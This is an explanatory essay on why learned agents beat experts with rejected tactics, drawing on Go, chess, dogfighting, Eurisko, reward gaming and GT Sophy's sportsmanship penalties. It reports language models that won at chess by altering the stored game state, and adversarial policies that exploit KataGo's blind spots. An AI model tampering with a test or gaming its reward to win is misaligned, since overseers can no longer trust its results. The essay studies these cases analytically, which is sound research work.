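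Shin and colleagues considered whether players had simply memorised the machine's moves. The players seem to have learned something more general. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games have reached new positions by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice.

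A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the programs caused the improvement, and the researchers left that question open. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps answer it. Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also describes another analysis, which found a gain of two percentage points within two years, with younger players improving considerably more than older ones. Older players may have had more habits to overcome, or they may have used the programs less.

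Using KataGo as the judge is somewhat circular, because a player who picked up a program's mistakes would also score well. This is less worrying given how much stronger the programs are than people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. But a program that is strong on average can still have blind spots, and people have used some of them to beat strong Go programs. Tesauro had warned of this problem in 1995. He noted that backgammon's dice force a learner into varied positions, whereas self-play in a game without dice can settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself.

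In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas directly to people. They looked for patterns in its network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They discarded patterns that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero already had or could not learn from examples, and then those that human games explained just as well. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

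One concept involved a queen sacrifice. White attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreats the bishop. Later White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. Giving up the more valuable piece breaks a basic principle of chess, but the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and White stands better. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle chose a natural developing move instead.

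Together the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. This is suggestive, but the sample was tiny and had no comparison group. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the final phase the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. The researchers suspected that familiar strategies were still influencing them. The grandmasters could learn only from AlphaZero's lines of play, but newer models can explain their moves in English, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, which might make such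 lessons easier.

Once people have learned a machine's tactic, they can pass it on. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment in which successive generations of participants learned a task from earlier players. In some groups, the first learners had machine players to learn from, and their odds of making the machine's move were about three times those of learners in all-human groups. Three generations later, the odds were still almost twice as high, and the groups that had started with machine players also earned more.

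### From board games to dangerous tasks

A rollout can test a backgammon move because it uses the same board, dice and scoring as the real game and leaves out nothing that affects the result. If a legal move wins more points against strong play over enough games, no other fact could make it a bad move.

Tesauro recognised that this advantage might not extend to fields such as robot control and financial trading, where one may be unable to simulate the whole environment. Where the experts' reason is danger, the accident itself has to enter the calculation. Suppose a tactic raises the chance of winning by Δ, a win is worth V, and the tactic adds a probability q of an accident that costs L. Using it pays off on average only if

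ΔV > qL.

In a board game there are no such accidents, so qL is zero and the tactic is better if Δ is positive. Falco's attacks won in the simulated dogfights, which is evidence about Δ, but the simulations left out the collisions that determine q and L.

The other two quantities can change whether the head-on attack is worthwhile. Suppose the attack raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, and a collision does 10,000 times as much harm as a practice win does good. The attack is then worthwhile in practice only if it causes fewer than one collision in 20,000 attempts. If a win in combat is worth 1,000 practice wins, the limit rises to one in 20. Removing the pilot lowers L, which is presumably why Banger wanted an uncrewed aircraft to take the shot. The training rule is therefore compatible with his wish, and Falco's wins do not show that the rule is a mistake.

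Defenders of the first view can reply that experts may also be wrong about q. Martyn's warning about the 5-2 split was an estimate of danger, and the experts who shared it had spent their careers playing the game. Estimates of physical danger may be even harder to correct, because a successful safety rule prevents the accidents that would show how dangerous the tactic is. Such estimates also go out of date. In 1953, when piston engines often failed, US regulators restricted twin-engined airliners to routes within 60 minutes of an airport. Jet engines were far more reliable, and in 1985 the regulators began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft with a good record. They based this on the rate at which engines failed in service, which is a measurement of q. A simulator that left out engine failures would have shown only that the direct route was shorter.

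Other limits may reflect what human pilots can do. Price, the Navy squadron commander, doubted the head-on shot partly because a pilot has so little time to aim it. The Air Force's 9,000-foot limit presumably also allows for human reactions, and a machine that aims as well as Falco did may not need the same margin.

Faster reactions help less at close range. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 450 knots each close the last 500 feet in a third of a second. In that time, even an instant 9 g turn would move one of them only about 16 feet to the side, roughly half the wingspan of an F-16. A machine might safely continue its attack well inside 9,000 feet, but within the last 500 feet both human and machine pilots are limited by how quickly the aircraft can turn.

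## The view that the win comes from what the contest left out

The second view is that learned policies can win with tactics experts reject because the contest leaves out part of the real activity. The AlphaDogfight Trials, for example, left out collisions. Every simulator or rulebook simplifies the activity it represents, and a program that optimizes only for points will eventually exploit those simplifications. The experts may then be right about the real activity, and the win shows only how far the contest differs from it. The inventor of one of the oldest such programs explained its success this way, which makes it one of the strongest cases for this view.

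### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used his program Eurisko to enter the national tournament of a war game called Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fought in a six-round knockout. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), fleet design decided most battles and tactics hardly mattered. Players chose about 50 features for each ship, such as its armour, engines and weapons, and a fleet could include up to 100 ships, so nobody could check every possible design.

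Most players settled on a similar fleet of about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun, light armour and fairly high agility. The game's designers had reached a similar design with a mathematical model. Lenat gave Eurisko a fleet of this kind to start from. Eurisko learned from simulated contests, though not by reinforcement learning. It changed the fleet at random, fought the new version against the old one, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into rules of thumb that guided its later changes. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, put the total at about 10,000 battles.

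The resulting fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of a big gun. Experienced players jeered at it. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the opponent's 20. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Most opponents resigned early, one before firing a shot, and Eurisko won the tournament.

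The tournament's rules suited this fleet in a way that a real war would not. After each battle, the organisers restored the winner's fleet to full strength, so losing 50 ships did not weaken Eurisko for the next one. In the first exchange, each enemy ship destroyed three-quarters of a ship on average, and each of Eurisko's ships destroyed about a twentieth of one. At those rates, the 46 survivors would have lost to a second fleet of 20 within about four exchanges.

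Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship, so agile that almost nothing could hit it. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat outlasted the rest of a losing fleet. The rules let a player leave one ship in the front line while the others withdrew for repairs, so the tiny ship could hold off defeat until the rest were ready to start again. Eurisko designed another ship solely to destroy such craft, though no opponent brought any. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that he could restart any battle he was losing, as often as he liked, and the opponent surrendered after a few calculations.

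Some gains came from even finer details. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

For 1982 the organisers banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless, and changed other rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final version only about a week before the tournament, which would have been too late for Eurisko to start from scratch. But its more general rules of thumb still worked. One was to choose settings close to an extreme but not at it. Most ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour, which made it almost the opposite of the old one. Players jeered again, but Eurisko won a second time. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end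 the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

Lenat did a good deal of the work himself. Each morning he read the results of the night's runs, removed rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone, although all the innovative designs came from the program. These are his own estimates, and it is hard to know how well Eurisko would have done without him. People could also find some of the same ideas unaided, since the fleet that took second place in 1981 was similar to Eurisko's but less extreme.

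Lenat concluded that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" in the game and that little of what it found would apply to real ships. He thought the game's lack of realism had helped Eurisko. Other players used rules that hold in real life, so they built reasonable fleets of the kind the designers expected. Eurisko had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like.

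### Gaps in the score and in the physics

Two cases from OpenAI helped make specification gaming a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. They show two different places where a contest can have a gap.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the first case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). People take the aim of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards its points for hitting targets along the course. An agent that OpenAI trained on the score found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

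The score therefore did not reward finishing enough. If human players average H points, the circling boat averages 1.2H. A bonus of more than 0.2H for finishing would have made an ordinary race worth more than circling, provided the boat could not do both. Human players don't need the bonus because they already want to finish.

In the second case, the reward was what the designers wanted and the gap was in the simulated physics. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were hidden and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. The seekers learned to climb over the walls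 with ramps, so the hiders started locking the ramps too.

The researchers had expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games, the seekers began to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. In the simulator, an agent could propel itself whether or not it was touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved along with it. A real person standing on a box could not do this, because pushing himself forward would push the box backward.

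A program can also try to win by tampering with the game instead of playing it. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported asking language models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, altered the stored state of the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did so without any hint, while the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when given one. Because the models had almost no chance of winning honestly, it was unclear whether they would also cheat when they had a fair chance. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of behaviour, gives its agents favourable starting positions, in thirty hard chess puzzles and twenty Go positions.

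### The repair test

Winning at chess by altering the position is clearly not a discovery about chess. Other cases are harder to judge, because every contest outside board games omits something. A win is an artefact only if it depends on what was omitted. A flight simulator leaves out both the debris and the colour of the aircraft, but the missing colour doesn't make a win an artefact. If any omission were enough, every win outside board games would be an artefact, and the label would tell us nothing about the tactic.

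One can check this with a repair test: restore the missing feature, retrain the agent with it, and replay the contest. The quantity to measure is

Δ = (best win rate with the tactic) − (best win rate without it).

A tactic is an artefact of an omission if Δ is positive while the feature is missing and falls to zero or below once the feature is restored. The policy has to be retrained with the feature in place. Otherwise it may lose only because it was never trained under the new conditions, when a small adjustment might make the tactic work again. The tester also has to check how the retrained agent wins, since it may be exploiting a different omission. The restored feature should be something real rather than a rule that bans the tactic, because a ban leaves nothing to measure.

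Adding a penalty that a contest left out can make a tactic rarer without eliminating it. In the doorway game, the 5-point crash penalty stops the robots from always pressing on. But against an opponent that presses on one time in five, pressing on and holding back are equally good, so two robots that each press on one time in five are in balance.

Eurisko's tiny ship failed a rough version of the test. Once the organisers had banned repairs, it had almost no use, and Lenat wrote that many of the program's other designs had become illegal or useless too. The test was rough because several rules changed at once, and because the ban did not necessarily make the game a more accurate picture of war. But the 1982 fleet won without big guns, as the 1981 fleet had, even though the new rules had made them much cheaper. The experts seem to have been wrong about big guns, at least within the game. The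 second win also shows the limits of fixing the rules, since the organisers closed the gaps they knew about and Eurisko won through new ones.

The boat would almost certainly fail. Clark and Amodei suggested remedies, such as letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, but did not report on a retrained boat. In hide-and-seek, the researchers made one repair, penalising agents for leaving the play area after hiders, in rare cases, learned to take a box and run away forever. They did not repair the physics that allowed box-riding, but the hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could use one. A tactic can therefore disappear from play because opponents have learned to counter it, even though the flaw in the simulator remains.

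### Two attacks on a Go program

The most thorough repairs so far have been to KataGo, the strong Go program that Shin and colleagues used to judge professionals' moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers learned only from their own side of these games, so they became good at beating KataGo rather than at Go in general. The researchers found two attacks, only one of which depended on how computers score the game.

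A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before counting. KataGo was playing under formal computer rules, which skip this agreement and generally leave such stones on the board. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it. The attacker secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passed when it could still have captured them. The attacker then passed too, and its stray stones cancelled out most of KataGo's territory. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

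Some people objected that KataGo had only done what a sensible human would do in a game that was already won. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo's training had included the formal rules and that they had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. KataGo had therefore made a real mistake in the game it was playing. Still, the attack fails the repair test, because under human scoring the players would remove the stray stones and KataGo would win easily. The researchers also repaired KataGo by stopping it from passing when a pass could change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

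The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo, and it found the second attack, known as the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

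The cyclic attack captures the ring during play, so it does not depend on how dead stones are counted. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, a very large advantage. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 by ordinary means in July 2026, but he received a head start of two stones. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), observers had thought that even one win would be a success for him.

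The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, yet the program loses to amateurs because it plays badly apart from its one trick. Wang and colleagues took this kind of circular result as a sign that the attacker was exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo. So the cyclic attack does come from an omission, but the omission was in KataGo's training, not in the rules of Go.

### What happened when KataGo practised

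The natural repair was to train KataGo on positions with rings, and from December 2022 its developers started 0.08% of its practice games from them. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, even without search the improved KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attack. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, the attacker won 47% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

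In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in the same way. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded practice on ring positions. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring.

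Newly trained attackers beat all three. The table gives their results along with the earlier ones.

| Attack | Defender | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | KataGo, 2022 | No search | 99.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Passing | KataGo, barred from passing early | No search | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Cyclic | KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
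| Cyclic, retrained | KataGo, May 2023, after practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Cyclic, retrained | KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Cyclic, retrained | KataGo, May 2024, after further practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Cyclic, retrained | Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Cyclic, retrained | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

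The defences made attacks harder and meant they required more resources, but none came close to removing the weakness. The new attacks used rings of different sizes or with different shapes inside. People hardly notice these variations and can deal with all of them once they know the idea, but the programs' defences against one variation did not reliably work against another. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined both kinds of network and reduced the original attack's success from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games. This is a clear improvement, but the attack was not adapted to the new network.

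Because the network type was not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, whose blind spots Tesauro had warned about in 1995. They also found a new attack that does not use rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot capture one in return because a rule against repeating positions forbids the move. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but became less effective with more search.

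The cyclic attack therefore survives the repair test, but only because the test includes retraining the attacker. Anyone who had replayed the original attacker against the improved KataGo would have concluded that the tactic no longer worked. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy, so a replay without retraining will often make a tactic look weaker than it is.

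Banger's position in 2020 was a little like KataGo's, since training rules had kept him from practising against head-on attacks. A person might close such a gap through practice faster than KataGo did. But his inexperience cannot fully explain why Heron's agent, Falco, won, because it also beat other programs with the same attack.

Neither the organisers nor Lockheed report a repair test of the head-on gun attack in their accounts of the trials. Such a test would mean adding collisions and debris to the simulator, retraining Falco and the agents it trained against, and replaying the fights. If the second view is right, Falco would give up the attack and go back to working its way behind the opponent. If the first view is right, it would keep attacking head-on, perhaps breaking off a little sooner. As in the doorway game, the result could also fall in between, with Falco taking the shot only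 when the other aircraft seems likely to turn away.

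## The view that the rule is part of the task

On the third view, when keeping the rule is part of the task, it does not matter whether a forbidden tactic would still work outside the contest, though the first two views differ on this question. A runner who takes a bus for part of a marathon finishes sooner but has not run a faster marathon. Likewise, an agent that wins a motor race by ramming the other cars has failed at racing, no matter how well ramming works. The repair test cannot settle such a case, because the simulated physics may be accurate and only the rule is missing.

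The best evidence for this view comes from GT Sophy, an agent Sony AI trained to play the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. Shortly before its first public race against champions, it was driving in a way that would have got it disqualified.

### Etiquette and stewards

Chess and Go software blocks illegal moves. Peter Wurman, who led the GT Sophy project, said in Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022) that in most games "the environment defines the rules" and protects players from each other. But a racing game lets one driver hit another, and referees called stewards review each incident afterwards and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. In Gran Turismo, a penalty forces the car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track.

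*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) lists etiquette as one of four skills a racer needs, along with car control, tactics and strategy. Drivers accept a little accidental contact. The rules on when a driver may deserve a penalty are ambiguous, and stewards also consider the context, such as how the contact affected the cars just afterwards. If the car in front brakes a fraction of a second early, the driver behind may be unable to avoid it, but a driver who always leaves enough room for that will never win.

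According to Nature's *Peer Review File*, one referee of the paper objected that etiquette seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. The developers replied that the line between acceptable and unacceptable collisions is imprecise and depends on context. Their own experience supported this, because they had tried and failed to define which collisions were the agent's fault.

### How GT Sophy learned to race

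Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so Sony AI trained each racing agent for 7 to 12 days on about 20 PlayStations, each running up to 20 cars. Ten times a second, the agent chose how to steer and whether to accelerate or brake. Its main reward was the distance it covered along the track, with penalties for leaving the course or hitting a wall. With rewards and penalties of this kind, an agent driving alone became faster than 95% of players in a reference set within a day or two.

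These rewards gave the agent little reason to overtake. If the car ahead was fast enough, the agent could collect a large reward by following it, without risking a collision. The developers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. They later measured the effect in races of four cars against four, where the teams share 39 points and 19.5 is a tie. Against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, agents with the passing reward scored 19.73 and agents without it scored 14.88.

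The passing reward also gave the agent an incentive to hit other cars, because the agent earned the same reward for gaining ground on a rival whether it outdrove the rival or pushed it off line. Collisions therefore needed a separate penalty. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) calls sportsmanship the hardest problem of the project.

### From pulling over to pushing

The game signalled to the agent that it had touched another car, but not who was to blame. Sony AI first tried the simplest solution, a penalty for every collision. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that in tests against drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the agent sometimes braked needlessly near other cars or gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties.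 It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the others to pass, and then drove round the track alone. This agent avoided collisions very well but did not race, which shows that an agent can fail the task by giving one rule too much weight as well as by ignoring it.

The developers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier on labelled collisions to identify the driver at fault, but they had too few examples. Instead they wrote rules by hand, using the data they had and their conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent found a way to hit opponents without a penalty. Wurman and colleagues reported that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents "much too aggressive".

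Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021 (two weeks, by Wurman's later account), the agents raced some of Polyphony's best drivers. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively when they tried to pass. The feedback was that the organisers would throw such agents out for poor sportsmanship.

### Why modelling blame made the driving worse

A more accurate penalty can produce worse behaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an agent earns 3 points for gaining a place and loses 10 for a collision if the program finds it at fault, and that the program detects nine in ten of the collisions for which stewards would blame the agent. If the agent pushed rivals aside in random ways, the average penalty would be 9 points per push, more than the 3 points gained. But the agent repeats whatever scores well. After enough training,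 most of its pushes will be ones the program misses, which earn 3 points with no penalty. Raising the program's accuracy to 99% might only mean that the agent takes longer to find these pushes.

A flat penalty for any contact leaves no such gap, because detecting contact requires no judgement. Suppose the penalty is F points, and that racing cleanly for a place leads to accidental contact one time in twenty. A deliberate push always involves contact, so it is worthwhile only if F is below 3. Clean racing has an average penalty of F/20, so it is worthwhile as long as F is below 60. Any penalty between 3 and 60 therefore deters pushing but not clean racing. Above 60, the agent does better to stay away from other cars.

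The upper limit depends on the agent's skill. If the agent touches another car only one time in a hundred, the limit rises to 300. This fits Sony AI's explanation that a flat penalty no longer made later agents timid because they had become better at driving close to other cars and had trained against better opponents. The limit's dependence on skill may also explain why raising the flat penalty failed at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks used. Collisions were especially hard to avoid there, so a penalty large enough to prevent pushing could easily discourage racing too.

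GT Sophy would have had difficulty learning from stewards' penalties even if the developers had had plenty of them. Its discount factor was 0.9896 for each tenth of a second, so a loss a minute after a collision would count for only about 0.2% of its size. A human driver who serves a penalty later in the lap remembers what it was for.

### The final penalties

In the last week before the event, Sony AI switched to a small penalty for any contact, with larger ones for the worst collisions. The agent's total was the weighted sum of three terms.

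| Penalty | When it applied | Size before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | Any contact with another car, whoever caused it | Fixed |
| Rear-end | Contact with a car in front | Square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | Rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, or contact in a curve unless an opponent had hit the agent from behind | Fixed |

The unsporting-collision penalty is still a crude model of blame. But a collision it misses reduces the agent's reward anyway, so the agent gains less by looking for exceptions. The developers also kept modelling blame in a later GT Sophy reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists that reward's terms, which include both a "complex penalty" that tries to determine fault and a flat penalty for any collision. Adding a model of blame to a flat penalty seems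 useful, but replacing the flat penalty with one seems dangerous.

Wurman and colleagues tested this by training variants of the agent that raced in October 2021, some without the flat penalty for any collision and others with no collision penalties at all. They raced these variants in teams of four against copies of the October agent, averaging each result over ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. The agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed. Test drivers and stewards judged both kinds much too unsportsmanlike, even though the first kind still had the more selective penalties.

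The training opponents mattered too. Self-play was inadequate here because human drivers are less precise than copies of the agent. A person may brake slightly early for a difficult corner, and an agent that has only followed copies of itself will hit the car from behind and get the penalty. In Go, an opponent's mistake never counts against the other player. Sony AI compared three groups of training opponents, training five agents from scratch against each. Agents trained on a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best on both points and collisions. Those trained against only the built-in drivers scored moderately and caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive opponents showed what the developers called "learned helplessness". They learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away and were not very competitive.

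People still had to choose which agent would race after the final reward was set. Training produced thousands of saved policies with slightly different skills. Automatic tests narrowed them down, a committee studied scores and videos, and Polyphony's test drivers raced the finalists and gave their opinions. People's judgement of good conduct therefore affected the result directly, as well as through the penalties.

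### The two races

In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on three tracks. GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40 points to 38. The third race, at Sarthe, counted double, and the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh and won overall, 86 to 70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) found that the agent had driven too slowly when other cars were some way ahead, which had rarely happened in training. On the last lap, one copy passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked and let him back through. Its training opponents had been too slow to retake a place, so it had little practice at defending one. Michael Spranger of Sony AI said in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike* that after the warning about aggression, the team lost because the agent was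 too timid.

In the 111 days before the rematch, the developers gave the agent a larger network, better opponents and more practice at catching and defending against other cars. In October, GT Sophy took the first two places in every race and won by 104 points to 52.

In July the agent committed two collision infractions and received one warning, while the humans committed one infraction. At Sarthe in October, the race with the most incidents, the agent received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which side drove more fairly, but they show that the agent could win under the stewards' rules even with its penalties counted.

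The win is weaker evidence that an agent can behave well without giving up any performance. GT Sophy was faster over a lap than the best humans, helped by quicker reactions and more exact information, and a faster car has less need to drive aggressively. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who refereed the paper, suggested a harder test of its passing skills: racing humans against earlier versions with similar lap times. This would also show more clearly what an agent gives up by obeying the rules.

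### Which norms belong to the task

The third view could easily be taken too far, because if experts may declare any move they dislike to be against the spirit of the contest, no agent can ever show that they are wrong. Some of what GT Sophy did contradicted experts without being unfair. Igor Fraga, a champion who raced against its lap times, said its way of taking corners had not been a possibility for drivers before "because we never realized it". Gerdes doubted an attempt to pass on the outside at the end of a straight, since experienced racers expect the driver on the outside to lose. The developers replied, in the same Nature file, that the attempt might have been worth making, and that the agent may have learned moves that people avoid only because it is "common knowledge" that they fail.

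These are disagreements about what works, so the first view fits them. One way to tell the two kinds of rule apart is to ask whether the experts would drop the rule if they saw the move succeed. A driver who avoids passing on the outside because it fails should try it if an agent makes it work. But a driver who objects to ramming already knows it works, so seeing it succeed again gives no reason to reconsider.

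Some norms are part of the task only because someone put them there. In the 2021 races, GT Sophy sometimes drove with two tyres on the grass. This was legal because the game counted a car as off course only when three or more tyres were out of bounds. When Sony released a version to Gran Turismo 7 players in February 2023, Polyphony wanted it to be an example of good racing style. Wurman told Digital Trends that driving on the grass was not quite what one could do in a real racing car, so the team trained the agent to stay within the track lines more. Ma and colleagues list a later reward that penalises the agent when even one tyre leaves the course. Nobody had learned anything new about whether driving on the grass was fast.

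An agent should therefore not be failed afterwards for breaking a norm that the organisers had not adopted. Organisers can adopt a norm without writing it down, however. Drivers who enter a race know that stewards will judge them, and GT Sophy's developers knew this too. They changed the agent before the event because they understood that the task included a standard they could not define.

An agent can also break a rule without failing the task. GT Sophy lost time to penalties at Sarthe but still won, as a football team can after conceding a free kick. Sports often penalise minor offences and reserve disqualification for serious ones. The agent that Polyphony's drivers rejected before the first event drove badly enough to merit disqualification, but the retrained agents that raced in July and October did not.

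It is harder to say who should decide which tactics are acceptable. Stewards ruled on the races, but test drivers at Polyphony, the game's developer, also helped decide which agents could enter, and the company chose the style of the released version. Their expertise is relevant, but the company has commercial reasons to prefer an agreeable opponent. No automatic measure has replaced human judges. Ma and colleagues had language models write racing rewards and used time in contact with other cars and time off the course as substitutes for human judgment, but noted that human experts typically judge the agents meant for release.

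### When a rule protects the people already winning

The most serious objection to the third view is that a norm may serve those who are already winning. If a community can exclude whatever beats it, its members will remain champions. The players who jeered at Eurisko's fleets had reputations to protect, and the organisers threatened to end the tournament if Eurisko won again.

One way to investigate a suspected case is to remove the rule and see who benefits. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) did this for two racing rules in simulated contests between a car in front, the defender, and a car behind, the attacker. In the paper's formal version of the rules, the defender is blocking when it is ahead and the two cars' sideways positions are within one car's width (1.8 metres) of each other. The one-motion rule forbids the defender to resume blocking after it has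 stopped. The enough-space rule forbids it to move in front of an attacker that is more than 1.5 metres per second faster and already within a car's width of the edge of the track.

Huang and colleagues calculated the cars' moves in two stages, without training a policy. First, a search compared many possible sequences in which the cars took turns, for three rounds, choosing a line one metre to the left or right of the centre. Then the program worked out a collision-free path for each car that followed those choices, adjusting each path to the other in turn until neither changed. The result showed who was ahead after six seconds and whether the defender had broken a rule. The defender lost 15 points for breaking one, while progress earned about one point per metre. In their main example the attacker drives at 12 metres per second and the defender at 10, so the attacker can gain at most 12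 metres on an open track, and an illegal block loses the defender more points than it saves.

They ran each case from 50 random starting positions. The table gives the attacker's average final lead in metres, where a negative number means the attacker was still behind.

| Rule and place | Neither car knows the rule | Both know it | Only the attacker knows it | Only the defender knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
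| One motion, straight | −2.10 | 4.27 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| One motion, corner | −1.96 | 2.50 | −1.96 | −1.96 |
| Enough space, straight | −2.10 | 1.46 | −2.10 | −0.52 |
| Enough space, corner | −1.96 | 0.86 | −1.96 | −0.64 |
| Both rules, straight | −2.10 | 4.78 | −2.10 | −0.52 |
| Both rules, corner | −1.96 | 3.20 | −1.96 | −0.54 |

Without the rules, a slower car could stay in front by swerving across the track whenever a faster one tried to pass. The rules let the faster car through, provided that both sides accounted for the one-motion rule. An attacker that did not account for it did not try the other side after the first block, so it gained nothing from the defender's restraint. These rules restrict the car ahead and help the challenger, rather than protecting incumbents.

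The experiment covers only two cars and very simple choices, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their search would be hard to extend to more cars or longer sequences. Their one-motion rule also has a weakness like that of Sony AI's hand-written rules. It considers only where the cars are relative to each other, so a defender driving straight would break it if the attacker swerved in behind, out and in again, even though a steward would see at once that the attacker had moved.

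### Judging a rule by its purpose

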